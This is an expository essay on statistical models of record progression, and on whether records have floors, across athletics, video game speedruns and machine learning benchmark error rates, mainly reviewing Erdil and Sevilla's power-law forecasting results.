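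People may instead search for improvements piece by piece. Suppose a task has ten parts, and a searcher can retry one part while keeping the best version of the other nine. After m tries at a part, the next try has a chance of about 1/m of improving it, and any such improvement is a record for the whole task. With ten parts to improve, records come ten times as often as in a single search after the same number of tries. The wait between records grows by about 10% each time, a factor of e^(1/10). Forty improvements take around 800 tries, compared with hundreds of quadrillions in a single search.

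A player can't splice together the best levels from different live runs, but a community can combine techniques by adding a new trick for one level to a route that already contains tricks for the others. This seems the most natural explanation so far for gaps that grow slowly. Once each part has improved several times, the decay exponent still reflects the tails of the separate parts. Before that, the steps shrink more slowly than the tails alone would imply.

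### A law with effort in it

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, approached progress without any random draws. The law of motion from that work makes the rate of improvement depend on the resources people put in and the level they have already reached. For a record time R and an input I it reads

relative improvement per unit of time = θ R^φ I^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace, λ measures how much extra effort helps at any moment, and φ measures how much harder progress gets as the record falls. (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the law for productivity, which is 1/R here, and call the second exponent β.)

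With constant effort, the record eventually falls as time to the power -1/φ. If records also arrive at a steady rate, this is the β = -1 curve with A = 1/φ. With exponentially growing effort, the record eventually falls exponentially, which is the β = 0 case. Erdil and Sevilla consider an intermediate case, which they call a resource overhang. A popular game attracts far more effort at the start than its difficulty warrants, so its records first follow the power curve, then fall exponentially once the overhang is used up. None of these cases has a floor, since under the law with positive φ, sustained effort can push the record below any positive value.

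Erdil and Sevilla got poor results when they fitted this law directly to the speedrun data, and they doubt that it explains the pattern. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still applies the law to software. It assumes that efficiency grows 1.25% for every 1% of growth in research input, though the exponent corresponding to φ is uncertain by around a factor of ten.

A poor fit is also common in fields with better data. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input fits significantly better than setting λ to zero, which means ignoring effort. One difficulty is deciding what to count as input. For a chess engine, it could be the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software, and in a young field the first number can grow much faster than the second. Speedruns have no reliable count of attempts, so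 the poor fit may be due to the lack of a measure of effort as much as to the law itself.

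## Athletic records and forecast limits that can now be checked

Researchers have been fitting floors to athletic records for decades, and some of those floors are now old enough to check. The published models differ mainly in whether they assume a floor. Some use a curve that must level off, some use one that never does, and others estimate from the data whether there is a floor.

### A curve that has to level off

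Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008), in *The Citius End*, collected 3,263 world records from 147 Olympic events between 1896 and 2007. They split each event's history into periods and fitted a separate curve to each one:

record = Δ e^(-a t′) + b

Here Δ is the improvement from the first record of the period to the last, and t′ is the calendar date (not the record index), rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the period. The constant a sets how sharply the curve bends, and b is the limit, which is a minimum in timed events.

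To find the periods, they fitted the curve to an event's first three records, then refitted it as they added each later record. Whenever the fit began to worsen, they started a new period with its own limit. Each period had to last at least six years and contain at least three records. This gave about 2.5 periods per event, and they took the event's limit from the last period.

This curve assumes that a limit exists and also that no event can have more improvement ahead of it than it had in its last period. The distance left to b at the end of a period is Δe^(-a), which is always less than Δ because a is positive. At the average a of 3, only 5% of Δ is left. It is therefore not very surprising that the records of 2007 came out at 99% of their limits on average.

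According to the results section, half of the 125 events suitable for forecasting would have a record within 0.05% of its limit by 2027, so only tiny improvements could follow. In a marathon, 0.05% is about four seconds. The abstract words the forecast differently, stating that half of all world records won't improve "by more than 0,05% in 2027" if present conditions last, which sounds as if those records would barely change between 2007 and 2027. The date was also uncertain, since the interval around 2027 ran from 2002 to 2120.

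Four events show how far some records have moved since.

| Event | Record at the end of 2007 | Record in 2026 | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men's marathon | 2:04:26 | 1:59:30 | 4.0% |
| Women's marathon | 2:15:25 | 2:09:54 | 4.1% |
| Men's pole vault | 6.14 m | 6.31 m | 2.8% |
| Men's 110 m hurdles | 12.88 s | 12.75 s | 1.0% |

The men's marathon and pole vault marks appear in World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026), a July notice from the sport's governing body. The hurdles time is in a September notice, World Athletics' *Ratified*, which also has an example of a record that hardly moved. Noah Ngeny's 1,000 metres time from 1999 stood for almost 27 years before Emmanuel Wanyonyi took 0.1% off it. (The 1,000 metres isn't an Olympic event, so it was not in the study.)

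Four events with recent records are too few to test a forecast about half of all events, and the forecast's 2027 date hasn't arrived. The two marathon records, however, cast doubt on the predicted limits. A typical event had about 1% left to improve in 2007, and the average margin of error on a limit was ±2.28%. Both marathon records have passed their limits unless those limits allowed far more improvement than most.

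The weak point is probably the assumption that the last period would continue. The curves fit well within periods, but a period lasted only 26 years on average, so a 20-year forecast had a good chance of extending into the next one.

### Limits estimated from many fast runs

Extreme-value methods also use the fast runs that just missed the record, which a record series leaves out. Arderiu and de Fondeville (2021), in *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon*, used the 200 fastest road-running times from 2001 to 2019 in each of six events, covering men and women at three distances.

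Times in such a sample that are faster than a strict enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whose shape depends on its tail index. The distribution has an end point only if the index is negative, and that end point lies below the threshold by the distribution's scale divided by the absolute value of the index. The fit can therefore imply either a limit or no limit. Here, as in many earlier studies of sport, the index was negative.

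Arderiu and de Fondeville call the end point the "ultimate time". In their model it can change linearly from year to year, so each value is the lower limit on times for one particular year. Fast times can also become more frequent from 2018, when elite runners widely adopted a new generation of shoes, but this doesn't change the end point.

The forecast limits for 2025 were 1:58:13 in the men's marathon, which nobody has beaten, and 57:08 in the men's half marathon. In August 2026 Yomif Kejelcha ran a half marathon in 56:51, about 14 seconds below the limit the trend gives for 2026. His time was still awaiting ratification in September.

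The forecast for the women's marathon was much further off. The model predicted a limit of 2:12:55 for 2025, with a margin of at most 49 seconds, and put the expected remaining life of the existing record, 2:14:04, at 15 years. Ruth Chepngetich ran 2:09:54 in Chicago in 2024. Tigst Assefa also beat the limit, running 2:11:04 in Berlin in September 2026, according to Athletics Podium's *Majors 2026 Review* (2026).

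### Trends without a limit

*Another step toward a two-hour marathon* (Downey, 2023) fits the simplest alternative, a straight line, to the speed of men's marathon records since 1970. If speed rises at a constant rate, the record time falls toward zero, though over a few decades the curve of record times looks almost straight.

*Statistical Prediction of Future Sports Records Based on Record Values* (2023) uses independent draws, as in the previous section, with β = 0, the case that has no floor. It forecasts the next relative improvement as the average of the past ones, counted from a fixed starting threshold.

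Jaime Sevilla and Jonathan Lindbloom's Bayesian model of records (2022) also assumes independent draws, and they designed it for cases where nobody kept the failed attempts. If lower is better, a year that sets a record x adds a factor f(x) to the likelihood, where f is the density of the distribution of results. A year that leaves the record R unbroken also counts as evidence, and adds the factor 1 - F(R), the probability that a result fails to beat R. The model then averages its forecasts over all plausible parameters, which can make a big difference. In one simulated example, it gave a 17% chance of passing a certain mark, while the true parameters gave 7%.

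Erdil and Sevilla later wrote that the model's findings for athletics may need revising. The model assumes that raw records follow a Gumbel distribution, whereas their power law with β = -1 implies that the *logarithms* of records do. If raw times follow a Gumbel distribution, the improvements in seconds shrink as 1/t and the predicted record eventually falls below zero, but if the logarithms do, the percentage improvements shrink as 1/t and the record stays positive. The two assumptions give nearly the same results over a fall of a few per cent, so the choice between them probably matters most for long forecasts and for series that have fallen a long way.

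### The two-hour marathon

On 26 April 2026 Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, the first finish under two hours in a race eligible for records. He took 65 seconds off Kelvin Kiptum's 2023 record, and Kejelcha finished 11 seconds behind him, also under two hours. World Athletics ratified the record in July.

Forecasters had been predicting for years when someone would run a marathon in under two hours. In 2011, Joyner and colleagues extrapolated the rate of improvement. In 2014, the statistics magazine *Significance* published a forecast from a linear trend with Gumbel-distributed yearly bests. The economist Simon Angus fitted a curve with diminishing gains to the records alone, and gives his successive estimates in Monash Lens' *Kenya's Sawe breaks the two-hour barrier*. Downey's earlier forecast, *On pace for 2-hour marathon in 2035* (2022), used a straight line.

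| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date for two hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joyner and colleagues | 2011 | 2021 to 2036 |
| Significance | 2014 | 2030 to 2037, perhaps a few years earlier |
| Angus | 2019 | May 2032 (10% chance) |
| Arderiu and de Fondeville | 2021 | 2028 (50% chance) |
| Downey | 2022 | 2035 |
| Downey | 2023 | 2033, give or take 6 years |
| Angus | 2023 | March 2027 |

Nearly all of these dates were too late. The 2011 range includes the right year but spans 15 years. *Factors Influencing Running Performance During a Marathon* (Venturini and Giallauria, 2022) cites only the early end of that range, 2021 to 2022. Arderiu and de Fondeville's model, which has a floor in any given year, did better than the straight line, which has none. Downey also fitted a line to the records since 1998 and got 2032, give or take five years, adding that he would bet on the early end.

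The crossing itself says little about whether a floor exists, because two hours was above the limits that Angus and Arderiu and de Fondeville had fitted. Angus's successive limits are more informative. With records up to 2018, when the best time was 2:01:39, his model gave an eventual limit of 1:58:05. After Kiptum's run the limit was 1:55:40, and after Sawe's it was 1:54:00. The record fell by 2 minutes 9 seconds between the first estimate and the last, while the limit fell by 4 minutes 5 seconds. By this estimate runners have more room for improvement now than they had in 2018. (The comparison is a little rough, since Angus based the 2023 figure on a more probable kind of run than the one in 2019.)

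A forecast limit that moves twice as far as the record is a poor guide to where the record will stop. Angus warns that each new record can have a large effect on such forecasts, and his original study had only 26 records, by Arderiu and de Fondeville's count.

### How sport compares with other fields

Sports records improve more slowly than records in other fields, which should make their floors easier to find. Berdahl and colleagues compared 171 series containing 5,278 records, each series with at least ten new records. They converted times to speeds and measured the average percentage gain per record. The gains were very small in most sports, larger in games such as Minesweeper and cup stacking, larger still in the growth rates of laboratory bacteria, and largest in technology.

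Their measure of burstiness is the standard deviation of the waits between records divided by the average wait. Both sports and technologies vary widely on this measure. Bacteria improve at a regular pace because their populations are very large and the experimenters measure them at fixed intervals. The burstiest technological series are the largest pumpkins and the tallest buildings. Their gains went from small and rare to large and frequent, so a floor fitted before the change would have been badly wrong.

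Records also come in clusters because one athlete can set many of them. In the women's pole vault, four athletes set 48 of the 55 records. Simulated draws from a fixed distribution reproduced almost none of the 171 series. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) also finds that the distribution shifts over time in a newer collection of data that includes Formula 1 racing and laboratory experiments. Average performance improves as a competition goes on, although poor attempts remain common.

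The marathon looked like an exception. Berdahl and colleagues compared the top 100 finishing times from different years of the same race and found that the early years differed from the later ones, while the later years were mostly alike. They concluded that a fixed distribution described current performance well, but wondered whether the attempts then under way to run a marathon in under two hours would change that. The men's record was 2:02:57 when they wrote this in May 2017, and it has since fallen by 2.8%.

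### Shoes, suits and rules

In 2017 Nike released the Vaporfly, a racing shoe with a light, responsive foam sole and a curved carbon-fibre plate. Laboratory tests found that it cut the energy cost of running by about 4%, which in theory makes a runner 2% to 3% faster. Starting from Eliud Kipchoge's 2018 marathon record, *A minimal power model for human running performance* estimates that a runner who used about 1% less energy at a given speed could finish in 1:59:58.

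Mabe and Smith (2026), in *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?*, tested how much the estimated limit on marathon times depends on allowing for a change in trend. They used the times of the ten fastest women in Chicago each year from 1998 to 2023 to estimate probabilities for 2024, the year of Chepngetich's record. With a single linear trend, the probability that the best possible time was under 2:10 was 3%. When they let the slope change in 2016, just before the new shoes arrived, it was 98%. The probability of an actual winning time under 2:10 rose from 1% to 25%.

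Both fits used the same runners and times. The result also depended on the date of the change. Moving it to 2013 gave 72% for the best possible time, and moving it to 2010 gave 47%. Mabe and Smith found strong evidence that the slope changed, but not necessarily in 2016. A forecaster in 2016 could not have included the change.

Arderiu and de Fondeville estimated how the shoes affected individual records by calculating equally rare times without them. By their estimate, Kalkidan Gezahegne's 2021 10 km record of 29:38 would have been 29:44, one second slower than the 2017 record. They compare the dispute over the shoes with the 2010 dispute over full-body swimsuits. *The phenotypic expansion and its boundaries* (2014), which builds on the piecewise exponential model, also reports an atypical trend in swimming and says that technical innovations might delay the expected shortage of new records.

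Sports authorities can change a limit too. In January 2020 World Athletics banned soles thicker than 40 mm and shoes with more than one plate. Berthelot and colleagues had to leave 22 events out of their forecasts, two because the javelin's weight had changed and the rest because of changes in weightlifting. The women's marathon has two records, because women in mixed races can follow male pacemakers. The mixed record is 2:09:54, and the women-only record, which Assefa set in London in 2026, is 2:15:41.

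Kipchoge had already run the marathon distance in 1:59:40 in Vienna in 2019, but he ran behind a rotating team of 41 pacemakers and not in an open race, so the time didn't count as a record. Anyone who publishes a lower limit on marathon times therefore needs to say which shoes, pacemakers and rules the limit applies to.

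## Video game speedruns: the first test of the power-law model

An old video game runs the same code today as on its release date, so its records are mostly free of the problems that new shoes and changing rules cause in athletics. The record series are also longer. Erdil and Sevilla took the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com and kept every category with at least 50 world records by 14 October 2022. That gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records, an average of 69 per category.

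Erdil and Sevilla first averaged the logarithm of the relative improvement over all 25 categories at each record index. The averages lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the index, as a power law requires. The spread between categories stays about the same from the early records to the late ones, so a single variance can describe the scatter. The pattern also appears in individual games, and their example is the any% category of *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*.

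### How the regression borrows strength across games

The regression fits the power law as a straight line, with log log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) against log t. On that scale, an improvement of 0.02 becomes -3.9, an improvement of 0.01 becomes -4.6, and each further halving subtracts another 0.69.

Ten records give only nine improvements, too few to estimate a slope precisely when the points are this scattered. The standard error on a single category's slope is about 0.44, so a game with a true exponent of -1 could easily have an estimated exponent of -0.6 or -1.4. Fitting one line to all 25 categories together would give a much more precise slope, but it would ignore any real differences between games.

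A random effects model treats the α and β of each category as draws from two normal distributions and estimates the mean and variance of both. It compares how much the 25 slopes differ with how much they would differ through noise alone, and attributes the excess to real differences between games. In the ten-record fit, noise contributes a variance of about 0.19 to each slope and real differences contribute 0.11, or 37% of the total. So the best guess of a game's exponent, given only its own slope, lies 37% of the way from the average of all games to that slope. The average was -1.297, so a game with a slope of -0.5 would get an exponent of about -1.0.

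### Forecasting the size of the next improvement

For the main test, Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and forecast all 1,481 later improvements. They compared it with the no-change baseline, a power law fitted separately to each category with no information shared between games, and an exponential moving average of each category's past improvements, which gives recent ones more weight.

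The separate power laws and the moving average could use every record before the one they were forecasting, whereas the random effects model could use only the first ten. The moving average also benefited from hindsight, because its weighting rate was the one that turned out to work best.

| Method | Mean L2 error | Mean L1 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 3.332% | 0.768% |
| Best moving average | 3.319% | 0.678% |
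| Separate power laws | 3.221% | 0.615% |
| Random effects model | 3.203% | 0.591% |

The L1 error is the average size of a miss. The L2 error is the square root of the average squared miss, so it depends mostly on the largest misses. The model's L1 error was 23% lower than the baseline's, which for a five-minute game means an average miss of 1.8 seconds instead of 2.3. Its L2 error was only 4% lower.

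The L2 gap is small because a few very large improvements, which none of the methods could predict, dominate the squared errors. When Erdil and Sevilla started the test after the 20th record instead of the 10th, the baseline's L2 error fell from 3.332% to 1.346%. The 250 improvements between the 10th and 20th records, a sixth of all cases, therefore produced about 86% of the baseline's squared error. Three records that each halved the previous time would produce that much error.

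Even so, the L2 difference between the model and the baseline is highly significant (p < 10⁻⁵). Erdil and Sevilla tested it by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the 1,481 forecasts and repeating the comparison on each one. A sample that happens to contain several of the enormous improvements makes both methods look bad, but the model still comes out ahead because it does better in almost every individual case. (They give no exact share. The caption of the relevant plot still has an "X%" where the number should be.)

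There is some reason to give that p-value little weight. The test includes only cases in which the record fell, so a forecast of no change was certain to be too low, and any positive forecast less than twice the actual improvement would beat it. The bootstrap also treats the 1,481 cases as independent, although improvements in the same game share an exponent and a step scale, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

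The moving average is a harder baseline to beat. The model's L2 error was 3.5% lower, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.15). That is still a respectable result for a model fitted only to the first ten records.

Sharing data between games helped most when the histories were short. With three records to start from, the random effects model had an L2 error of 3.285%, against 3.538% for the separate power laws, 3.546% for predicting no change and 3.790% for the moving average. With 30 records, each game has enough data of its own, and the separate power laws had a slightly lower error than the random effects model, at 1.252% against 1.272%.

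### Forecasting the record eight weeks ahead

To forecast the record on a given date, Erdil and Sevilla fitted another regression to each category, regressing the logarithm of the wait between records on the record index. Blind search would give a slope of 1. If the slope was positive, meaning the waits were growing, they drew future waits from the fitted line and its scatter. Otherwise they drew at random from the category's past waits, since a falling line would imply that records eventually come faster and faster without limit.

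They used the separate power laws instead of the random effects model for the sizes of the improvements. They simulated eight weeks at a time, starting from every record between the 15th and the 45th in each category, for a total of 775 starting points.

The L2 error was 3.17%, about a fifth lower than the 3.99% from predicting no change (p < 10⁻⁶). This reduction was far larger than the one in the test on single improvements, and it solved the problem that Sevilla's 2021 study had left open.

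The starting dates probably helped, though. Every forecast began on the day of a new record, and records tend to bunch together, so the following eight weeks were likely to contain more records than usual. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* measured this bunching in nine fields, not including speedrunning. The longer a field had gone without a record, counted in attempts, the longer the next one tended to take. If speedruns behave the same way, the advantage over the baseline should be smaller for forecasts that start months after the last record. The simulation draws each wait independently of the one before, so it can't reproduce the bunching.

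### Ten records imply a floor and fifty do not

Erdil and Sevilla later refitted the random effects model to the first 50 records in each category. They don't discuss how this fit differs from the ten-record one, but readers can compare the two using the tables in their paper.

| | First 10 records | First 50 records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvements used | 225 | 1,225 |
| Average β | -1.297 | -0.934 |
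| 95% interval for the average | -1.514 to -1.081 | -1.011 to -0.858 |
| Standard deviation of β between games | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Step scale, A | 0.131 | 0.083 |
| Floor at the average β | Yes | No |

On average, the same 25 categories therefore have a floor if we fit the model to their first ten records, but not if we fit it to their first fifty. If the exponents follow the fitted normal distributions, about four in five categories have a floor under the first fit and fewer than one in four under the second. The second interval just includes -1, and Erdil and Sevilla conclude that they can't say with confidence whether the typical speedrun has a floor.

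The two intervals don't overlap, so noise is unlikely to explain a change this large. The later improvements were bigger than expected from the first ten records. The typical 30th improvement is 0.16% under the ten-record fit and 0.35% under the fifty-record fit. By the 49th improvement, the fifty-record estimate is 2.6 times the ten-record estimate.

The ten-record fit did best in the forecasting test, so a model can evidently forecast the next few dozen improvements better than other models even if its exponent is on the other side of -1 from the exponent fitted to a longer series.

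Unreliable early records could explain part of the change. In the discussion under *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, Sevilla warned that the first recorded time in a category basically reflects whoever first thought of submitting a run. If that time is unusually slow, the first improvement is unusually large, and the fitted line starts too high and falls too steeply. This affects a short series much more than a long one. If the first improvement in every game were twice as large as the trend implies, the ten-record exponent would be 0.24 too steep and the fifty-record exponent only 0.05 too steep, which would explain about half the difference between the two fits.

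Missing records would have the opposite effect. If players had set several records before anyone entered one on the site, the real index would be higher than the recorded one, and the early improvements would seem to shrink too slowly. Erdil and Sevilla consider the data quite reliable from about 2010.

Timing runs in whole seconds may also flatten the later part of the series. For a five-minute game, the ten-record fit puts the 49th improvement at about a quarter of a second. A leaderboard that counts whole seconds would record that as either no improvement or a full second, so the small improvements that do get recorded look larger than they were. In a two-hour game, the same proportional improvement would be about six seconds, and rounding would hardly matter. Refitting the model separately to short and long games would show how much of the change comes from rounding.

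Another possibility is that improvements don't follow a single power law, but shrink quickly at first and more slowly later. In that case each exponent correctly describes its own stretch of records, but extending either one to infinity is risky.

### Where the two curves lead

The integral formula turns both fits into record curves. The table shows the record as a percentage of the first record, for a series with the average α and β.

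| Record index | Ten-record fit | Fifty-record fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80% | 81% |
| 50 | 74% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 65% | 15% |
| Limit | 64% | 0 |

The curves are a percentage point apart after ten records and only five points apart after fifty. By then, a game with a first record of one hour would have a record of about 44 minutes on one curve and 41 on the other. The fifty-record curve passes the other curve's floor at around the 95th record, not very far beyond the 69 records that an average category in the dataset already had.

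These percentages leave out the noise, which makes the average improvement 1.8 times the typical one. Including the noise lowers the fifty-record curve from 69% to about 52% at the 50th record, and from 48% to about 28% at the 1,000th.

Every real game has a minimum completion time, but the second fit implies that records for the typical game in the dataset were not yet close enough to it for improvements to shrink faster than 1/t.

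### Trend breaks

Neither fit allows for trend breaks. Erdil and Sevilla saw clear breaks in some games but left modeling them to later work. Only a few of the 25 categories had a break, and none appeared to have more than one, so there was very little data for testing a model of breaks.

The researchers also tried hidden Markov models, in which a series switches between unobserved states. One state might represent slow refinement and another rapid improvement after a discovery. When fitted properly, these models tended to become deterministic. Their performance depended heavily on the exact rule assumed for the hidden state, and they did no better than the simple regression.

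A break makes the fitted power law less steep because it puts large improvements late in the series. Suppose a game follows the ten-record fit for 24 improvements, and a discovery then restarts the same sequence from its first, largest step. A single line through all 49 improvements would have a slope of about -0.70 instead of -1.297. The game would seem to have no floor, even though its records approach one both before and after the discovery.

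Breaks of this kind would have to occur in about 15 of the 25 games to explain the whole difference between the two fits. Erdil and Sevilla found them in only a few, so the breaks probably account for a small part of the difference, unless many games had smaller breaks that are hard to see in a plot. Sevilla found hints of something like this in 2021, when he plotted improvement relative to the first run in each category and some curves were S-shaped, with progress speeding up before it slowed down.

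Players keep finding new techniques even in very old games. In *Super Mario 64*, a technique called "carpetless" became necessary for any competitive 120-star run, according to Push to Talk's *Meet the Fastest Gamer Alive*. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024), a classification of glitches in old games, notes that players still search for new ones. Any% rules let runners use glitches to reach the ending, while glitchless categories require them to play largely as the developers intended, so trend breaks should be more common under any% rules.

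Better execution can have a similar effect without a new glitch. Some moves in *Super Mario Bros.* require a change of direction on every frame, and Walker reports that players switched to keyboards for a while to manage them. Many have since gone back to controllers, partly because LeKukie found new ways to hold and flick the controller. So equipment and technique change in speedrunning too, even if the game stays the same.

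Players have often been wrong about where records would stop. Gameplay's *Speedrun Science* recounts that after Kosmic finished *Super Mario Bros.* in 4:55.913 in September 2018, people thought for two years that nobody could get below 4:55. Niftski did it in April 2021. In March 2023, Suigi set a 16-star record in *Super Mario 64* that led many observers to call the category dead. GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario 64 speedrunning sees its "first 16 star world record"* reports that Suigi beat that record more than three years later.

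*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* proposes a model with breaks built in. Each attempt is either radical, replacing every component of the current best solution at random, or incremental, working on a single component until it improves and then moving on to the next. In this model, the number of records after n attempts grows like n/log n, much faster than the log n of blind search. The model also reproduces the bursts and long stalls in the data. But it predicts only the timing of records, not the size of the improvements, so we can't use it to predict β or how a break would change it.

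Other sources might have more data on breaks. A commenter on Sevilla's 2021 post recommended the racing game *TrackMania*, which has more than 15 years of records on dozens of tracks, including many sudden exploits. Another suggested tool-assisted runs, which would separate the discovery of techniques from the skill needed to perform them. Sevilla agreed that he would like to see those data.

### Which games got into the sample

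Erdil and Sevilla repeated the analysis on the 1,000 most popular games, which gave them 53 categories, and the results didn't change significantly. The findings don't seem to depend on using only the most popular games, though both samples required at least 50 records.

That requirement leaves out any game whose players ran out of improvements early. A game that reached a nearly perfect time after 20 records and then stopped would be good evidence for a floor, but it would not be in the dataset. The average exponent across all games could therefore be steeper than -0.934. This bias isn't certain, because the rule counts records regardless of their size, and players of a game with a precise clock can set 50 records in tiny steps.

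The same rule affects the forecasting test. A forecaster who has seen a game's first ten records doesn't know whether forty more will follow, but the test included only games where they did. If games often reach 50 records because a discovery revived them, this selection would also help explain why later improvements were larger than predicted from the first ten records.

The threshold would have excluded *Super Mario Bros.*, the game with perhaps the best-known candidate for a floor. By the community spreadsheet's count, it had only 41 any% records even in September 2023.

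## Error rates on machine learning benchmarks

The second study in Erdil and Sevilla's 2023 paper applies the power-law model to machine learning, where there are many more series of records than in speedrunning but each is much shorter. Erdil and Sevilla downloaded results up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark scores. They kept the measures that run from 0% to 100%, such as accuracy and precision, and converted every score to an error rate. The resulting data contained 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, an average of 3.6 per benchmark. The longest series had 14 records.

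The paper also states that the final dataset contains only benchmarks with eight or more records, which can't be right. Eight records make seven improvements, so 435 such benchmarks would have at least 3,045 improvements, about twice the reported number. The regression uses a different rule, which fits the totals. It includes any benchmark with at least four records, and 254 benchmarks qualify. Those have 1,221 improvements between them, which leaves 331 for the other 181 benchmarks, or just under two each, as expected for series with two or three records. Erdil and Sevilla never explain the discrepancy. Perhaps they meant eight results of any kind, including those that set no record.

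### An exponent well above -1

They held back each benchmark's last improvement for a forecasting test and fitted the random effects model to the other 967, measuring each improvement as a drop in log-odds. The estimated decay exponent was β = -0.573, with a 95% interval from -0.686 to -0.460, and the step scale was A = 0.213. The model predicts a floor only when the exponent is below -1. The estimate is more than seven standard errors above that threshold, so the model predicts no floor for these benchmarks.

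Take a benchmark that starts at an error rate of 50%, where the log-odds are zero. By record 13, the integral formula lowers the log-odds by

0.213 × (13^0.427 - 1)/0.427 = 0.99

which is an error rate of about 27%. (Adding up the twelve steps exactly gives 25%. Steps of average size, which are 1.8 times as large as typical ones because of the noise, would give about 13%.) On this curve the error rate reaches 1% at around record 230 with typical steps, or record 70 with average ones.

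Unlike the speedrun fit, the benchmark fit uses the same exponent for every benchmark. Erdil and Sevilla tried letting the exponent vary between benchmarks, but the best estimate of the variation was close to zero, and setting it to zero did not make the forecasts worse. I don't think this is evidence that all benchmarks are alike.

The benchmarks had an average of only 3.8 fitted improvements each, so the data could hardly reveal a difference, and a few benchmarks in the sample could be close to a floor without being detected.

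### Two forecasts that agree and two limits that don't

Erdil and Sevilla forecast the 254 improvements they had held back. They compared the power law with exponential decay, in which each improvement is a constant fraction of the one before.

| Method | Mean L2 error | Mean L1 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Exponential decay | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Power-law decay | 16.93% | 10.61% |

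The power law's L2 error is 30% below the baseline's (p < 10⁻⁵), compared with 4% below for speedruns. As in the speedrun test, the baseline was at a disadvantage because the record was broken in every case. The models were also fitted with a little hindsight. Erdil and Sevilla held back only the last improvement in each series, so a forecast for an early benchmark could use later results from other benchmarks.

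The two decay models perform almost equally well, and the paper is inconsistent about how to interpret this. It describes the comparison as too noisy to pick a winner, but it also says that small differences in the table become statistically significant, and it later mentions "some limited evidence" for the power law. Its overall conclusion, repeated in Epoch AI's summary, is that the data can't settle the form of the decay.

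The choice between exponential decay and a power law with β = -0.573 matters because only exponential decay implies a floor. An exponential curve with the same first and fifth improvements as the fitted power law has steps that are each 79% of the previous one. Starting from 50%, five improvements bring the error rate to 33% on the exponential curve and 34% on the power-law curve. Real improvements vary too widely for anyone to distinguish the two on a single benchmark. Yet the exponential curve never goes below 26%, while the power-law curve goes to zero. Success at forecasting one more improvement is therefore no evidence for either limit.

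### How often a large jump comes

The scatter also determines how often sudden large improvements should occur on a benchmark. Erdil and Sevilla give an example with β = -0.5 and a first improvement of 1 unit of log-odds. After about 55 improvements, the typical step has shrunk to 0.135, so another step of 1 unit would be 7.4 times the typical size. That is two standard deviations above the trend, which should happen about 2% of the time. They conclude that about one improvement in fifty is an order of magnitude larger than the recent ones. About 2% of the model's actual errors were this large, which matches the calculation.

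The estimate is rough. With the fitted variance of 1.16, a step 7.4 times the typical size occurs about once in 30 improvements, and a step ten times the typical size about once in 60. The frequency also depends on what counts as recent. Comparing each improvement only with the previous one, which is just as noisy, gives a tenfold jump about once in 15 improvements. Most of these jumps are ordinary steps that follow unusually small ones.

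### The case for room to improve

Erdil and Sevilla argued that improvements should shrink quickly close to a floor. The exponents for speedruns do cluster near -1, but the machine learning exponent is much shallower, so they inferred that error rates in 2021 were still far above the lowest achievable values.

They suspected, however, that most benchmarks have some irreducible error, in which case a pace with β near -0.5 can't continue and improvements must eventually shrink faster. They saw no sign of that slowdown in the data. The paper's conclusion says only that the models "weakly suggest" all this, while Epoch AI's summary says without that qualifier that benchmarks "aren't close to saturation".

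Some irreducible error comes from mistakes in the answer key. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The question asks which biotic (living) factor could affect the growth of an animal population. The key lists the destruction of the ozone layer as the answer, but the right answer is a sudden reduction in the animals' food, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

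Estimates of how common such errors are differ by test:

| Source | What it covers | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yue and Vance | 5,406 MMLU questions | 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions |
| Label-error review | Ten common datasets | 3.3% wrong on average |
| Taiwanese exams | Answer keys compared across years | About 0.09% disagreement |

The MMLU count comes from a December preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, as reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). It is 1.2% of the questions tested, and the undisputed questions may contain more errors. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites the 3.3% average and a rate of 23.7% for one dataset with poor annotation guidelines. The Taiwanese figure is from *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which treats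 it as a lower bound on the error of any evaluation that uses those exams.

Wrong answer keys can account for a good part of the errors that strong models still make. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of a medical benchmark flagged 125 questions as wrong, ambiguous, outdated or having more than one defensible answer. Removing them raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points, and one model's error rate fell from 13.2% to 10.1%. A language model did the audit, so some flags may be mistaken.

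Such a floor has almost no effect on a record series until the error rate gets close to it. Suppose 3.3% of the answer keys are wrong and a model always loses those points. If its error rate on the other questions falls from 40% to 30%, the true improvement is 0.44 in log-odds and the measured one is 0.42. If the rate falls from 2% to 1%, the true improvement is 0.70 but the measured one is only 0.21. A series that starts at 50% and reaches 27% by its thirteenth record would therefore look much the same with or without the wrong keys. The 2021 data could support the claim that there was room to improve, but they gave little evidence of whether a floor existed at lower error rates.

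A model's error rate can fall below the floor set by mistakes in the answer key if the model saw the test's answers in training and reproduces the wrong ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes unusual agreement with wrong keys as a warning sign of this, but not as proof, because a model may tend to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key without having seen it.

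### What happened to the benchmarks

The room was there. Later benchmarks fell faster than the fitted curve would have suggested, and many then filled up.

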